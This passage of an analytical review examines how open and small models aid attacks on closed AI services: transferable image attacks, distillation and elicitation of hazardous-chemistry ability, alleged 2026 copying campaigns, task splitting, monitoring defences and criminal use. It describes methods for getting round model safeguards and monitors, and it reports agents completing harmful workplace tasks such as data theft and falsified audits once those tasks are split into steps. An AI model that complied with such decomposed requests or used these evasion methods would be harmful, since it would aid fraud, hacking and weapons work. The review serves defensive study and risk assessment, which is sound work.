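The encoders stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from a better search. An open model can therefore become more useful to attackers long after its release. Adding more encoders helped little. A fourth version of CLIP raised O-Attack's average across six commercial models only from 81.4% to 82.2%.

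*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also reports better transfer than seven earlier methods. The closed targets included GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Claude 4.7 and Gemini 3.1, and the surrogates included an open vision-language model with about 1 billion parameters.

High success rates in this field depend on a lenient definition of success. In Nie and colleagues' tests, the closed model captioned both the altered image and the picture it was supposed to resemble, and a language model scored the captions' similarity from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.5 counted as a success. Across the six commercial models, 81.4% of images passed, but the average score was 0.67. Given those two figures, at most about two-thirds of the images could have scored 0.9 or higher, and the true share may be much lower.

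Newer models resisted somewhat better. O-Attack succeeded on GPT-5.5 64% of the time when the model answered without reasoning, compared with 77.2% on GPT-5.4. Letting GPT-5.5 reason at length raised the rate to 70%, perhaps because the model was still reasoning from a misread picture.

Tricking a model into describing a road as a market doesn't give the attacker dangerous knowledge, as help with a harmful request might. It harms people who rely on the model to see correctly. Nie and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a set of unsafe pictures, including violent and sexual ones. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the originals as unsafe but only 9.1% of the altered versions, and Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. A website that uses such a model to moderate uploads would let most of the altered pictures through.

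These results therefore don't contradict those of Schaeffer and colleagues, who looked for images that would make a model comply with harmful requests. An attack that causes a misreading has to fool only the part of the system that interprets pictures. A jailbreak also has to overcome the language model's refusal training, which may explain why it transfers less easily.

### What access the attacks need, and how long they last

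Premise 3, that the closed service exposes what the method needs, is true of almost every service. A user can send text to all of them and pictures to many. The attacks in *ContextualJailbreak* also require the attacker to supply the model's side of an earlier conversation. APIs often allow this so that apps can resend a chat's history, but a normal chat window doesn't. When Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues put the same conversations into a single message, the share of top scores on their four open models fell from 90% to 29%. A company could therefore weaken this attack by rejecting replies its model never wrote, though this would inconvenience customers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons.

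The service's classifiers still check the finished attack, and they vary in quality. Nahin and colleagues tested attacks from Llama 3.1 8B against four widely available moderation tools, and on average about 82% got past them. This suggests that off-the-shelf filters are a weak defence, but frontier systems may use different ones.

Premise 2, that what the user gains carries over to the stronger model, has much less support for small models. Text attacks built on a small surrogate have worked very well against GPT-3.5 Turbo, moderately well against some closed models from 2024 and 2025, and poorly against others of similar age. None of these studies tested such attacks on GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. The evidence is much stronger for attacks that make a model misread an image, where attacks built on small encoders have worked against several companies' recent models.

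Even a successful attack may not last. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues shared their full collection of attacks only with the affected companies, which can block those attacks or train their models to refuse them. Fixing the underlying weakness is harder, because an attacker can use the same surrogate to search for a new version. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that companies retest their deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears. A company can run the same search on the new model, and unlike an outside attacker, it can also see what its own classifiers catch.

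## Training small open models on a closed model's answers

When Angell and colleagues trained a surrogate on a target's harmless answers, attacks developed on the surrogate worked better against the target. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation, and it can also make the open model more capable. Unlike steering or attack transfer, distillation passes ability from the closed system to a model the user controls, even if the closed system never gives a harmful answer.

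### How a student learns from text

The term comes from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects. In the original method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Training reduces this error:

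$$-\sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}} \log p_i^{\text{student}}$$

In a toy example, the teacher predicts the word after "The dog chased", giving "cat" a probability of 66%, "ball" 24% and "car" 10%, and the student learns from all three probabilities. Lambert points out that customers of closed services can't do this, because the services don't return enough information. Customers can instead save the teacher's text and fine-tune the student to predict it. If the teacher writes "cat", the error is just $-\log p_{\text{cat}}^{\text{student}}$.

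The student learns less from each token this way. But over many answers the teacher would write "cat" about two-thirds of the time and "ball" about a quarter, so the average error is the same as in the formula above. With enough text, the student learns roughly the same preferences. Withholding log-probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it. The student also doesn't need to share the teacher's vocabulary.

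### Permitted distillation, copying and elicitation

Most distillation is ordinary engineering. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. For example, DeepSeek trained existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1, its large reasoning model, to make the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, two of which appeared in the proxy-tuning experiments.

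Rival developers can train their models on a closed model's answers without permission. Anthropic has described campaigns in which companies used false accounts to collect millions of answers, in breach of the terms of service, to improve their own general-purpose models. The dispute is mainly about fraud and competition, although the resulting models may also lack the closed model's safeguards.

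An elicitation attack is much smaller and has a narrower aim. The attacker asks the closed model about a harmless subject close to the harmful task, then uses the answers to train an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. Unlike in task splitting, the attacker needs the closed model only while collecting answers, and the open-weight model then works alone.

### What elicitation attacks achieved

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested such attacks on eight hazardous-chemistry tasks taken from an earlier test of Anthropic's safeguards. Their main teacher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from 2024. The students were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, all in public versions that no longer refused harmful requests. They collected several thousand answers about harmless chemistry, screened out substances that might have been directly useful for the tasks, and trained each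 student on the rest. They calculated the performance gap recovered using a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model.

Llama 3.1 8B, the only small model of the four, recovered 24.7% of the gap. Llama 3.3 70B recovered the most, at 38.8%. A small model can therefore gain from training on a closed model's answers, but in this experiment about three-quarters of the gap remained.

Kaunismaa and colleagues used two baselines to check that the students' improvement came from the closed model's answers. One trained each student on its own answers, and the other trained it on open chemistry textbooks from high-school to undergraduate level. The amounts of text were roughly comparable, but both baselines produced little improvement or made the student worse. This is fairly good evidence that the closed model's answers contributed something, although textbooks differ from those answers in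 format as well as content. Neither baseline tests training on answers from a large open-weight model, which would avoid the closed service altogether.

The team then varied the teacher and the training material, using Llama 3.3 70B as the student. The table gives every result as a share of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even when another model was the teacher.

| Teacher | Subject of the training answers | Gap recovered |
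|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless chemistry close to the tasks, main data set | 38.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | The same | 71.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless chemistry close to the tasks, second data set | 33.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A related topic in the same branch of chemistry | 28.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Biology | 16.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Another branch of chemistry | 7.4% or 11.2%, depending on the topic |
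| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hazardous chemistry, excluding substances in the test | 50.9% |

Using a newer teacher made the largest difference. The student learned from Claude 4 Opus, but the 71.1% is the share of the gap to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it recovered. Suppose the untrained student scores 1, the older model 3 and the newer model 5. A trained student that scores 2.4 has recovered 70% of the gap to the older model but only 35% of the gap to its own teacher. On one of the eight tasks, the student recovered about 180% of the gap to the older model, meaning that it did considerably better than that model.

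The student therefore nearly matched a closed model that had been state of the art less than a year earlier. AISI and others have measured a similar lag for the best open-weight models, but here the researchers achieved it by training an existing model on a modest set of answers. Within the Anthropic and OpenAI families, each new teacher also produced a better student than the previous one did. Someone who downloads an open-weight model today could keep improving it as stronger teachers appear, so a test at release may understate what the model can later do.

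Training on more answers also improved performance, which kept rising up to the largest data set on some tasks but levelled off early on others.

The subject of the answers also mattered. Answers on the subjects furthest from the target recovered 17% or less. The small difference between the two closest harmless subjects could be due to chance, but the drop to another branch of chemistry is much larger than the margin of error. Kaunismaa and colleagues find this somewhat promising for defenders, who might need to restrict only a narrow area of harmless knowledge.

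Training on hazardous chemistry answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for the second set of harmless answers. Safeguards that limit a user to harmless answers therefore remove about a third of the gain. Switching to a newer teacher more than made up for this loss, since harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus helped more than hazardous ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A student trained on answers from a classifier-guarded system recovered 49.0% of the gap, about the same as the 47.2% for one trained on answers from an unguarded model.

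All the results in the table come from a student with 70 billion parameters, so they don't establish how much a newer teacher would improve a small student. The main comparison suggests that a small student would gain less. Today's small models may also start out more capable than Llama 3.1 8B. If so, they would have less to gain from an old teacher and could perhaps learn more from a new one.

### How to grade an answer nobody can safely test

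These percentages depend on judging technical answers without carrying out the steps they describe. Kaunismaa and colleagues first tried a method from earlier safety research. They had a strong model write many good answers to each task, listed the technical terms that appeared often, and counted how many of these each new answer contained.

Keyword counting gives an answer credit for mentioning the right things even when they are in an impossible order. It also counts every omission equally, although some matter far more. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap by this measure, compared with 38.8% under the stricter method.

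In that method, a grading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judges how well a new answer and a reference answer each handle the main stages of the task. The final score runs from 0 to 8, and 4 means the two are equally good. The reference answers don't have to be correct, because they serve only as a fixed point of comparison. Kaunismaa and colleagues also controlled the length of the answers, since both grading methods tend to give longer ones higher scores.

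To check the graders, chemical-weapons experts compared 120 pairs of answers on four of the eight tasks. The comparison method picked the same answer as the experts 88% of the time. Counting technical keywords matched their choice 75% of the time, barely better than choosing the longer answer, which matched it 72% of the time.

A test with harmless chemistry showed a further problem with the keyword lists. The team took published procedures that experts had checked and graded them as if a model had written them. The procedures averaged 4.6 under the comparison method, against 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8 for Llama. But they contained about 40% of the expected keywords, the same as Llama's answers, while Claude's contained 82%. The keyword lists came from AI models' answers, so answers that resembled a strong model's writing scored higher, even than procedures known to work.

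Keyword counting can overstate the ability of distilled models in particular, because a student trained on Claude's answers tends to use Claude's vocabulary. The lower figures are therefore more reliable, but they still rest on a model's judgement. The comparison method missed about half of the mistakes that the team planted. The grader can also invent claims about an answer, a risk the team reduced by averaging several gradings.

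The experts judged only which of two written answers was more likely to work, and the better answer could still fail. Nobody tested the answers in a laboratory. The study therefore measured an improvement in the instructions, but not whether a person would achieve more with them. Measuring that would require a trial with human participants, which would have to use harmless substitutes for tasks this dangerous.

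### The imitation debate

Researchers have argued about whether distillation transfers ability or only style. In early 2023, developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some of these models looked almost as good as ChatGPT. To examine this, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Crowd workers rated the models' answers highly, but targeted tests of knowledge and ability showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered well.

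The student models had learned ChatGPT's confident, fluent style but not its accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more by building better base models than by collecting more answers to imitate. Anyone who accepted this in 2023 had good reason to think that a small model couldn't learn much from a closed model's answers.

The newer results contradict that conclusion less than they might seem to. Gudibande and colleagues found that broad imitation was ineffective but narrow imitation worked much better. Elicitation attacks are narrow, because the student model is trained on thousands of answers about one subject and tested on closely related tasks.

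Kaunismaa and colleagues also directly tested whether the student gained only by copying the teacher's style. Their training answers on unrelated subjects were similar in length and format to those on closely related chemistry, so if style explained the whole gain, both sets should have helped about equally. The answers on unrelated subjects helped far less, but still recovered 7% to 17% of the gap, so style, or some general improvement, may account for part of the gain from the closer subjects.

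Since 2023, open models have also become better even before they are trained on a teacher model's answers, which is the change Gudibande and colleagues expected to matter most. Teacher models now often reason at length before they answer, too, so a student model can train on the steps as well as the result. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that data without those steps would be very hard to train on. The small R1-distilled models exist because DeepSeek had full access to its own model's reasoning. Companies with closed models usually hide their models' reasoning, and rivals have worked hard to get it.

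### The copying campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One such network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers.

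The alleged campaigns then grew. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026*, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of such campaigns.

| Developer | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure | Period of the September count |
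|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

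The September counts total about 190 million exchanges, but they cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says some developers also used Claude to grade other models' answers, clean up data they had already collected and write software for their own research.

Much of the effort went into getting Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic doesn't normally show in full. One developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the developer then used the successful techniques on a larger scale.

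Lambert says that finding suitable prompts is often the hardest part of building such a data set, which may explain why several companies allegedly used their own customers' conversations. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as their own models' work. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If so, people who had chosen a Chinese model had private documents and passwords sent to an American company without their knowledge.

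On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

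China's foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", as Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Its spokesperson attributed the country's progress to technological self-reliance. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and accused the US of a double standard. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li complain that the agencies gave no evidence.

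China's commerce ministry had already responded to similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to a summary of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Even if US companies have used Chinese models in the same way, as the ministry says, that does not settle whether the accused companies used fraudulent accounts.

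None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba hadn't answered the Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The expert they interviewed, a former research head at SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

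Outsiders can't easily check the accusations. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, other firms' observations, but most of that evidence is private. Anthropic also competes with the companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips. The official advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 months after the first versions of both. Later updates to R1 and V3 might explain this, but the agencies don't say so.

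### How much the copying explains

Even if the accusations are accurate, the copying may not have improved the companies' models much. In an Interconnects article responding to the February disclosure, Lambert judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. He estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3. That much data could meaningfully improve a model, but Lambert doubted that it was crucial.

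One reason is that developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems whose solutions a program can check, such as maths or coding tasks, and training makes its successful approaches more likely. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers can't replace this stage. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as a helpful starting point for reinforcement learning. The developer notes that DeepSeek successfully trained one early reasoning model without any such data, though less efficiently.

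Lambert reports in *How distillation is used today* that teams building fully open models have struggled to use the most capable models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better.

These arguments conflict with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. The agencies also say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to help. US export controls had interrupted customers' access to Fable 5 until the end of June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the timing supports Lambert, at least on whether Fable 5 made much difference.

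Lambert's estimate of the total, however, predates the September counts. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges alone would total roughly 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though many may have been shorter or served another purpose. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Lambert and the Zyphra developer know the work first-hand, and they also build open models and use synthetic data. A convincing answer would require training the same model with and without the copied data, and none of the parties has published such a comparison for the accused companies' models.

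The campaigns are at best indirect evidence about small models. Most of the resulting models, including Kimi K3, are large. Anthropic says Alibaba used the data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 but doesn't say which sizes benefited, and Alibaba has released small Qwen models before. The campaigns show that people can collect enormous numbers of a closed model's answers despite active defences, but not how much of that model's ability would fit into 8 billion parameters.

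A closed model's abilities could still reach small models in two steps. A large developer could distil the closed model into a large open-weight one, and anyone could then distil that into a small one. The closed model's company could not interfere with the second step, since the large model's full reasoning would be visible and there would be no accounts to suspend. But the large model's release would matter more than the small one's, because the small model would only pass on an ability that was already public.

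Anthropic reports that in its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Kaunismaa and colleagues, however, found that training on distant subjects helped little in elicitation attacks. The results may differ because their experiment used thousands of answers to improve one skill, while the campaigns collected millions of exchanges and, in many cases, the reasoning behind them. General reasoning might carry over to distant subjects better than factual answers do. If Anthropic is right, restricting a narrow area of harmless knowledge would do little against large-scale copying. But Anthropic hasn't published figures, so its finding is hard to weigh against a detailed experiment.

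### What closed services can do, and who pays for it

Account checks are the most direct defence. Anthropic bans accounts that it links to resellers, can require users to prove their identity, and has tightened checks on its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which people often exploited to set up false accounts.

A large grey market helps people evade such checks. Uren describes suppliers who provide foreign phone numbers, payment services and forged documents, and agents who recruit people in low-income countries to pass in-person verification. Chinese users can pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because some resellers also sell records of the users' conversations to AI developers. Many of the customers are students, academics and programmers with no interest in copying a model. Stricter checks therefore affect many people like them, and a developer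 can still buy records of other people's conversations.

Companies can also look for patterns across accounts. Tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts stand out, even though each request may look ordinary. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions that generate far more traffic than one person could. This monitoring works much better against large copying campaigns than against elicitation attacks. A few thousand questions about harmless chemistry could come from a teacher or a small business, and an attacker could spread them over several months.

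The advisory also recommends that companies share what they find, because a developer blocked by one can turn to another. According to Anthropic, for example, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, gave up when the safeguards interfered, and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

Hiding the reasoning makes each answer less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and the service encrypts the original. Lambert thinks Google probably hid Gemini's reasoning for similar reasons, although early research on reasoning models had relied on it. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for programmers to see why a model made a mistake and for users to decide whether to trust an answer.

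The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, so that training on them is less useful. This could work without alerting the copier, but a customer the company wrongly suspects would also get worse answers and might never find out. For someone who relies on the model for medical or engineering work, that could be more harmful than an open refusal.

A company can also limit access to the model itself. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't available to the general public. Uren argues that the export controls on Fable and Mythos probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only by preventing nearly everyone from using the models.

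Elicitation attacks are harder to stop without refusing harmless questions. The classifier-guarded system that Kaunismaa and colleagues tested refused 99.92% of their ordinary chemistry questions, and even refused to name the easiest and safest chemical to make, so it would have been useless to a student doing homework. The researchers suggest that companies could instead reserve advanced scientific help for people they have vetted. A university laboratory could probably pass the vetting, but an independent researcher or a school in a poorer country might not.

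## Splitting a task between a weak model and a strong one

Task splitting combines two models while the user is working, whereas elicitation attacks combine them during training. The strong model does the parts of a task that are hard but harmless, and the weak model does the parts that are easy but harmful. Jones and colleagues argue that many harmful tasks divide this way, so a combination of models can be unsafe even if each model is safe on its own. Because the user never asks the closed system for anything it should refuse, they don't break its safeguards, and even a system that refused every harmful request would still help them.

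Jones and colleagues exclude from their threat model anyone who could produce the harmful output unaided. They therefore describe two reasons someone might combine models, which are to automate the whole process so that it runs many times without them, or to produce something beyond human ability. Their experiments mostly concern automation.

### The code experiment

The goal in the main experiment was to produce a useful program with a deliberate security flaw. Someone might contribute such code to an open-source project and exploit the flaw after others had installed it. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming problems at the level of an advanced class and suggested three flaws for each, for a total of 300 cases.

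The strong model received only the programming problem and wrote an ordinary program. The weak model then edited the program to add the flaw. GPT-4 judged the result a success only if the program solved the problem and contained the flaw. Jones and colleagues paired three closed models (Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) with five open-weight ones.

| Weak model | Alone, one prompt | Alone, task split into steps | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
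|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 39.0% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (about 47 billion parameters) | 25.3% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 31.3% |

The Claude models almost always refused when given the whole task. Haiku succeeded in at most 3% of cases, and Sonnet and Opus never did. Llama 2 70B rarely refused but usually couldn't write a working program. Llama 2 70B and Opus together succeeded 42.7% of the time.

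The choice of weak model mattered much more than the choice of strong one. With Opus, success ranged from 4.0% to 49.7% depending on the weak model, but switching between versions of Claude never changed a weak model's result by more than 10 percentage points. Size explains little of the difference between weak models. Mistral 7B did better than a Llama model ten times as large, and Llama 2 13B did worse than Llama 2 7B. Willingness to comply may matter more, since Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models heavily to refuse. But most of the open-weight models nearly always answered these prompts, so differences in their skill at editing code probably mattered too.

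Other tasks showed a similar pattern. For sexually explicit images, the closed model DALL-E 3 made an innocent picture and the open model Stable Diffusion altered it. This succeeded in 14% to 54% of cases, depending on the type of scene, compared with at most 12% for either model alone. On 130 hacking scripts, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Opus, while Mistral 7B never got above 6.2%. In a fourth experiment, Mistral 7B and Opus wrote tweets meant to turn particular people, simulated by GPT-4, against a politician. Combining the models helped most when the same tweets had to work on two people.

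### How much the weak model contributed

Using GPT-4 as the grader is a weakness, since even some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help. They considered it too expensive to have experts check all 12,000 outputs. The image results make it less likely that the grader created the pattern, because the researchers labelled the images themselves without knowing which method had produced each one. A more serious weakness is that a model generated the programming problems, and each needed only a single script. Real projects are larger, and other programmers often review new code, but nobody tested whether the flaws would have survived a review.

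The gain from combining Mistral 7B with Opus also depends on which model the person already has. Adding Mistral to Opus raises success from 0% to 49.7%, while adding Opus to Mistral raises it by about 25 points. Mistral alone therefore reaches roughly half the combined success rate on supposedly frontier-level work, and Mixtral did slightly better alone than with Haiku. Llama 2 70B is a clearer example of a combination in which both models are necessary, but it isn't small. The clearest small example is Llama 2 7B, where success rose from 0% to about 10%.

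The hardest objection is that if the harmful part is easy, a competent programmer can do it by hand, without a second model. They could ask Opus for a secure program and then weaken it. Real misuse can work like this. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT questions such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than how to build a bomb, and had put the answers to use himself.

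Jones and colleagues' focus on automation partly answers this objection. A programmer can weaken one program by hand but not thousands, and someone who can't program may be unable to weaken even one. The small model therefore mostly saves skilled people labour and gives unskilled people an ability they lack. None of the experiments included human participants, so they don't measure either effect.

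The comparison with jailbreaks is also incomplete. Jones and colleagues made only limited attempts to jailbreak the Claude models and acknowledge that better jailbreaks might have beaten the combinations on some tasks. They argue that combinations would still matter if jailbreaking became difficult or impossible.

### Harder questions and newer closed models

Brown and colleagues ran that comparison on tasks that a weak model could not do alone. They started with 4,800 machine-written questions about biology and cybersecurity and kept those that several capable models answered the same way, Claude refused, and weak models usually got wrong. Only about 1% met all three criteria, including the 50 multiple-choice biology questions they used for the attacks.

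Qwen2.5 7B broke each question into smaller, harmless-looking ones, sent them to the closed model and used the replies to choose an answer. In a second version, the researchers first trained Qwen to get better at splitting harmless questions. The table compares both versions with the best of four jailbreak methods.

| Closed model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Splitting | Splitting, after training |
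|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |

On most of these models, splitting did about as well as the best jailbreak or somewhat worse. On GPT-5, the model most resistant to jailbreaks, it did far better. This supports Jones and colleagues' prediction that splitting will matter more as jailbreaking gets harder. In a separate test on questions the strong model would answer anyway, splitting did worse than asking directly, so the gain comes from avoiding refusals, not from the extra computation.

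However, the rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what the user gained. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so GPT-5 alone scored well below chance, which is about 25% on a four-option test. Brown and colleagues define uplift as the improvement over the weak model alone. Qwen, the weak model, scored close to chance, so the uplift with GPT-5 is roughly 25 points. The researchers also chose questions that neither model could manage alone, so the test is good at detecting a benefit from combining models but is a poor guide to how many harmful tasks have that structure. They relied on agreement between models instead of having experts check the answers, and answering a multiple-choice question correctly is much easier than completing a dangerous project.

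GPT-5 also answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions. Splitting is therefore easier to detect in practice than in the ideal case, where every request to the strong model is harmless.

### Splitting without a weak model

Sometimes the strong model will do every part of the task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven AI agents (models that can operate software) on 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace, including stealing data and falsifying audit records. GPT-4o split each task into about six steps, and a single agent then carried out every step, with no memory of the earlier ones.

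Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks and completed at most 2.8% when given each task whole. When the tasks were split, they completed between 42.7% and 68.3%. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in using the software rather than refusals.

The Claude 3 models had almost never succeeded when Jones and colleagues had one model do every step. The tasks probably explain the difference. In the code experiment, one step openly asked for a security flaw, so it needed a model that would comply. Kothamasu and colleagues designed their tasks so that each step could look harmless, and automated filters passed about 97% of the steps. A weak model is necessary only when some step remains openly harmful and the user can't or won't do it themselves.

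Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the unsplit tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B without refusals. It never refused but completed none of them, which supports the claim that small models can't do such work alone. The experiment didn't pair the small model with a strong one, so it doesn't show what the small model would have added.

The result is the opposite for easier crimes. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), an uncensored Llama 3.1 8B had the highest predicted scores for useful help when researchers broke requests into harmless-looking parts. Larger and newer models did not consistently score higher. A fraudster with that small model might have little reason to use a closed system as well, so releasing the small model could add to the risk even if nobody combines it with a stronger one.

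### What the company can see

Filters that check one request at a time can detect little harm in a split task. Brown and colleagues tested how well Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter, separates attacks from harmless prompts. The score is the chance that the filter ranks an attack as more harmful than a harmless prompt, so guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces of split tasks. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

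A company can do better by looking at a user's whole history. Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps each user's most suspicious requests and judges them together. With a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. But when attackers mixed in many harmless requests, the monitor wrongly flagged many more innocent users. The method also relies on linking all of a person's requests, which fails if they use several accounts or companies.

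A small open-weight model makes this monitoring harder. When one closed agent does every step, its developer has a record of the whole task. But if the user runs the openly harmful step on their own computer, the developer sees only the harmless steps, which may look like a student's or a programmer's ordinary work.

### Attackers who used open and closed models together

Criminals and suspected spies already use both kinds of model. The security company CrowdStrike found four hacking groups that used Claude and open-weight DeepSeek models between May and August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. One group used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in a campaign that targeted Argentine health care and compromised at least 15 organisations. CrowdStrike says the groups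 used several models partly to exploit differences in their safeguards, which is close to what Jones and colleagues predicted.

The match is only partial, because all four groups also got around the models' safeguards, often by persuading them that the hacking was authorised testing, so they were not limiting the closed model to harmless work. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also a leading open-weight model, not a small one. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes another campaign that used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro, against governments in Asia and financial companies. The article doesn't specify what each model did, so it is evidence that attackers use both kinds of model in the same campaign, but not that they divide tasks by difficulty and harm.

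Finding two models on an attacker's computer can also be misleading. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found from one attacker's logs that the attacker had used DeepSeek for the main work of the attack and Claude Code only for minor jobs such as testing the connection.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports more direct signs of splitting, found in attackers' own records of their prompts. Some attackers spread risky work across several sessions and files, and one who met resistance from a censored model switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task. Mostly, though, attackers simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. The results depended heavily on skill, with novices getting tools that worked poorly and experts building sophisticated ones.

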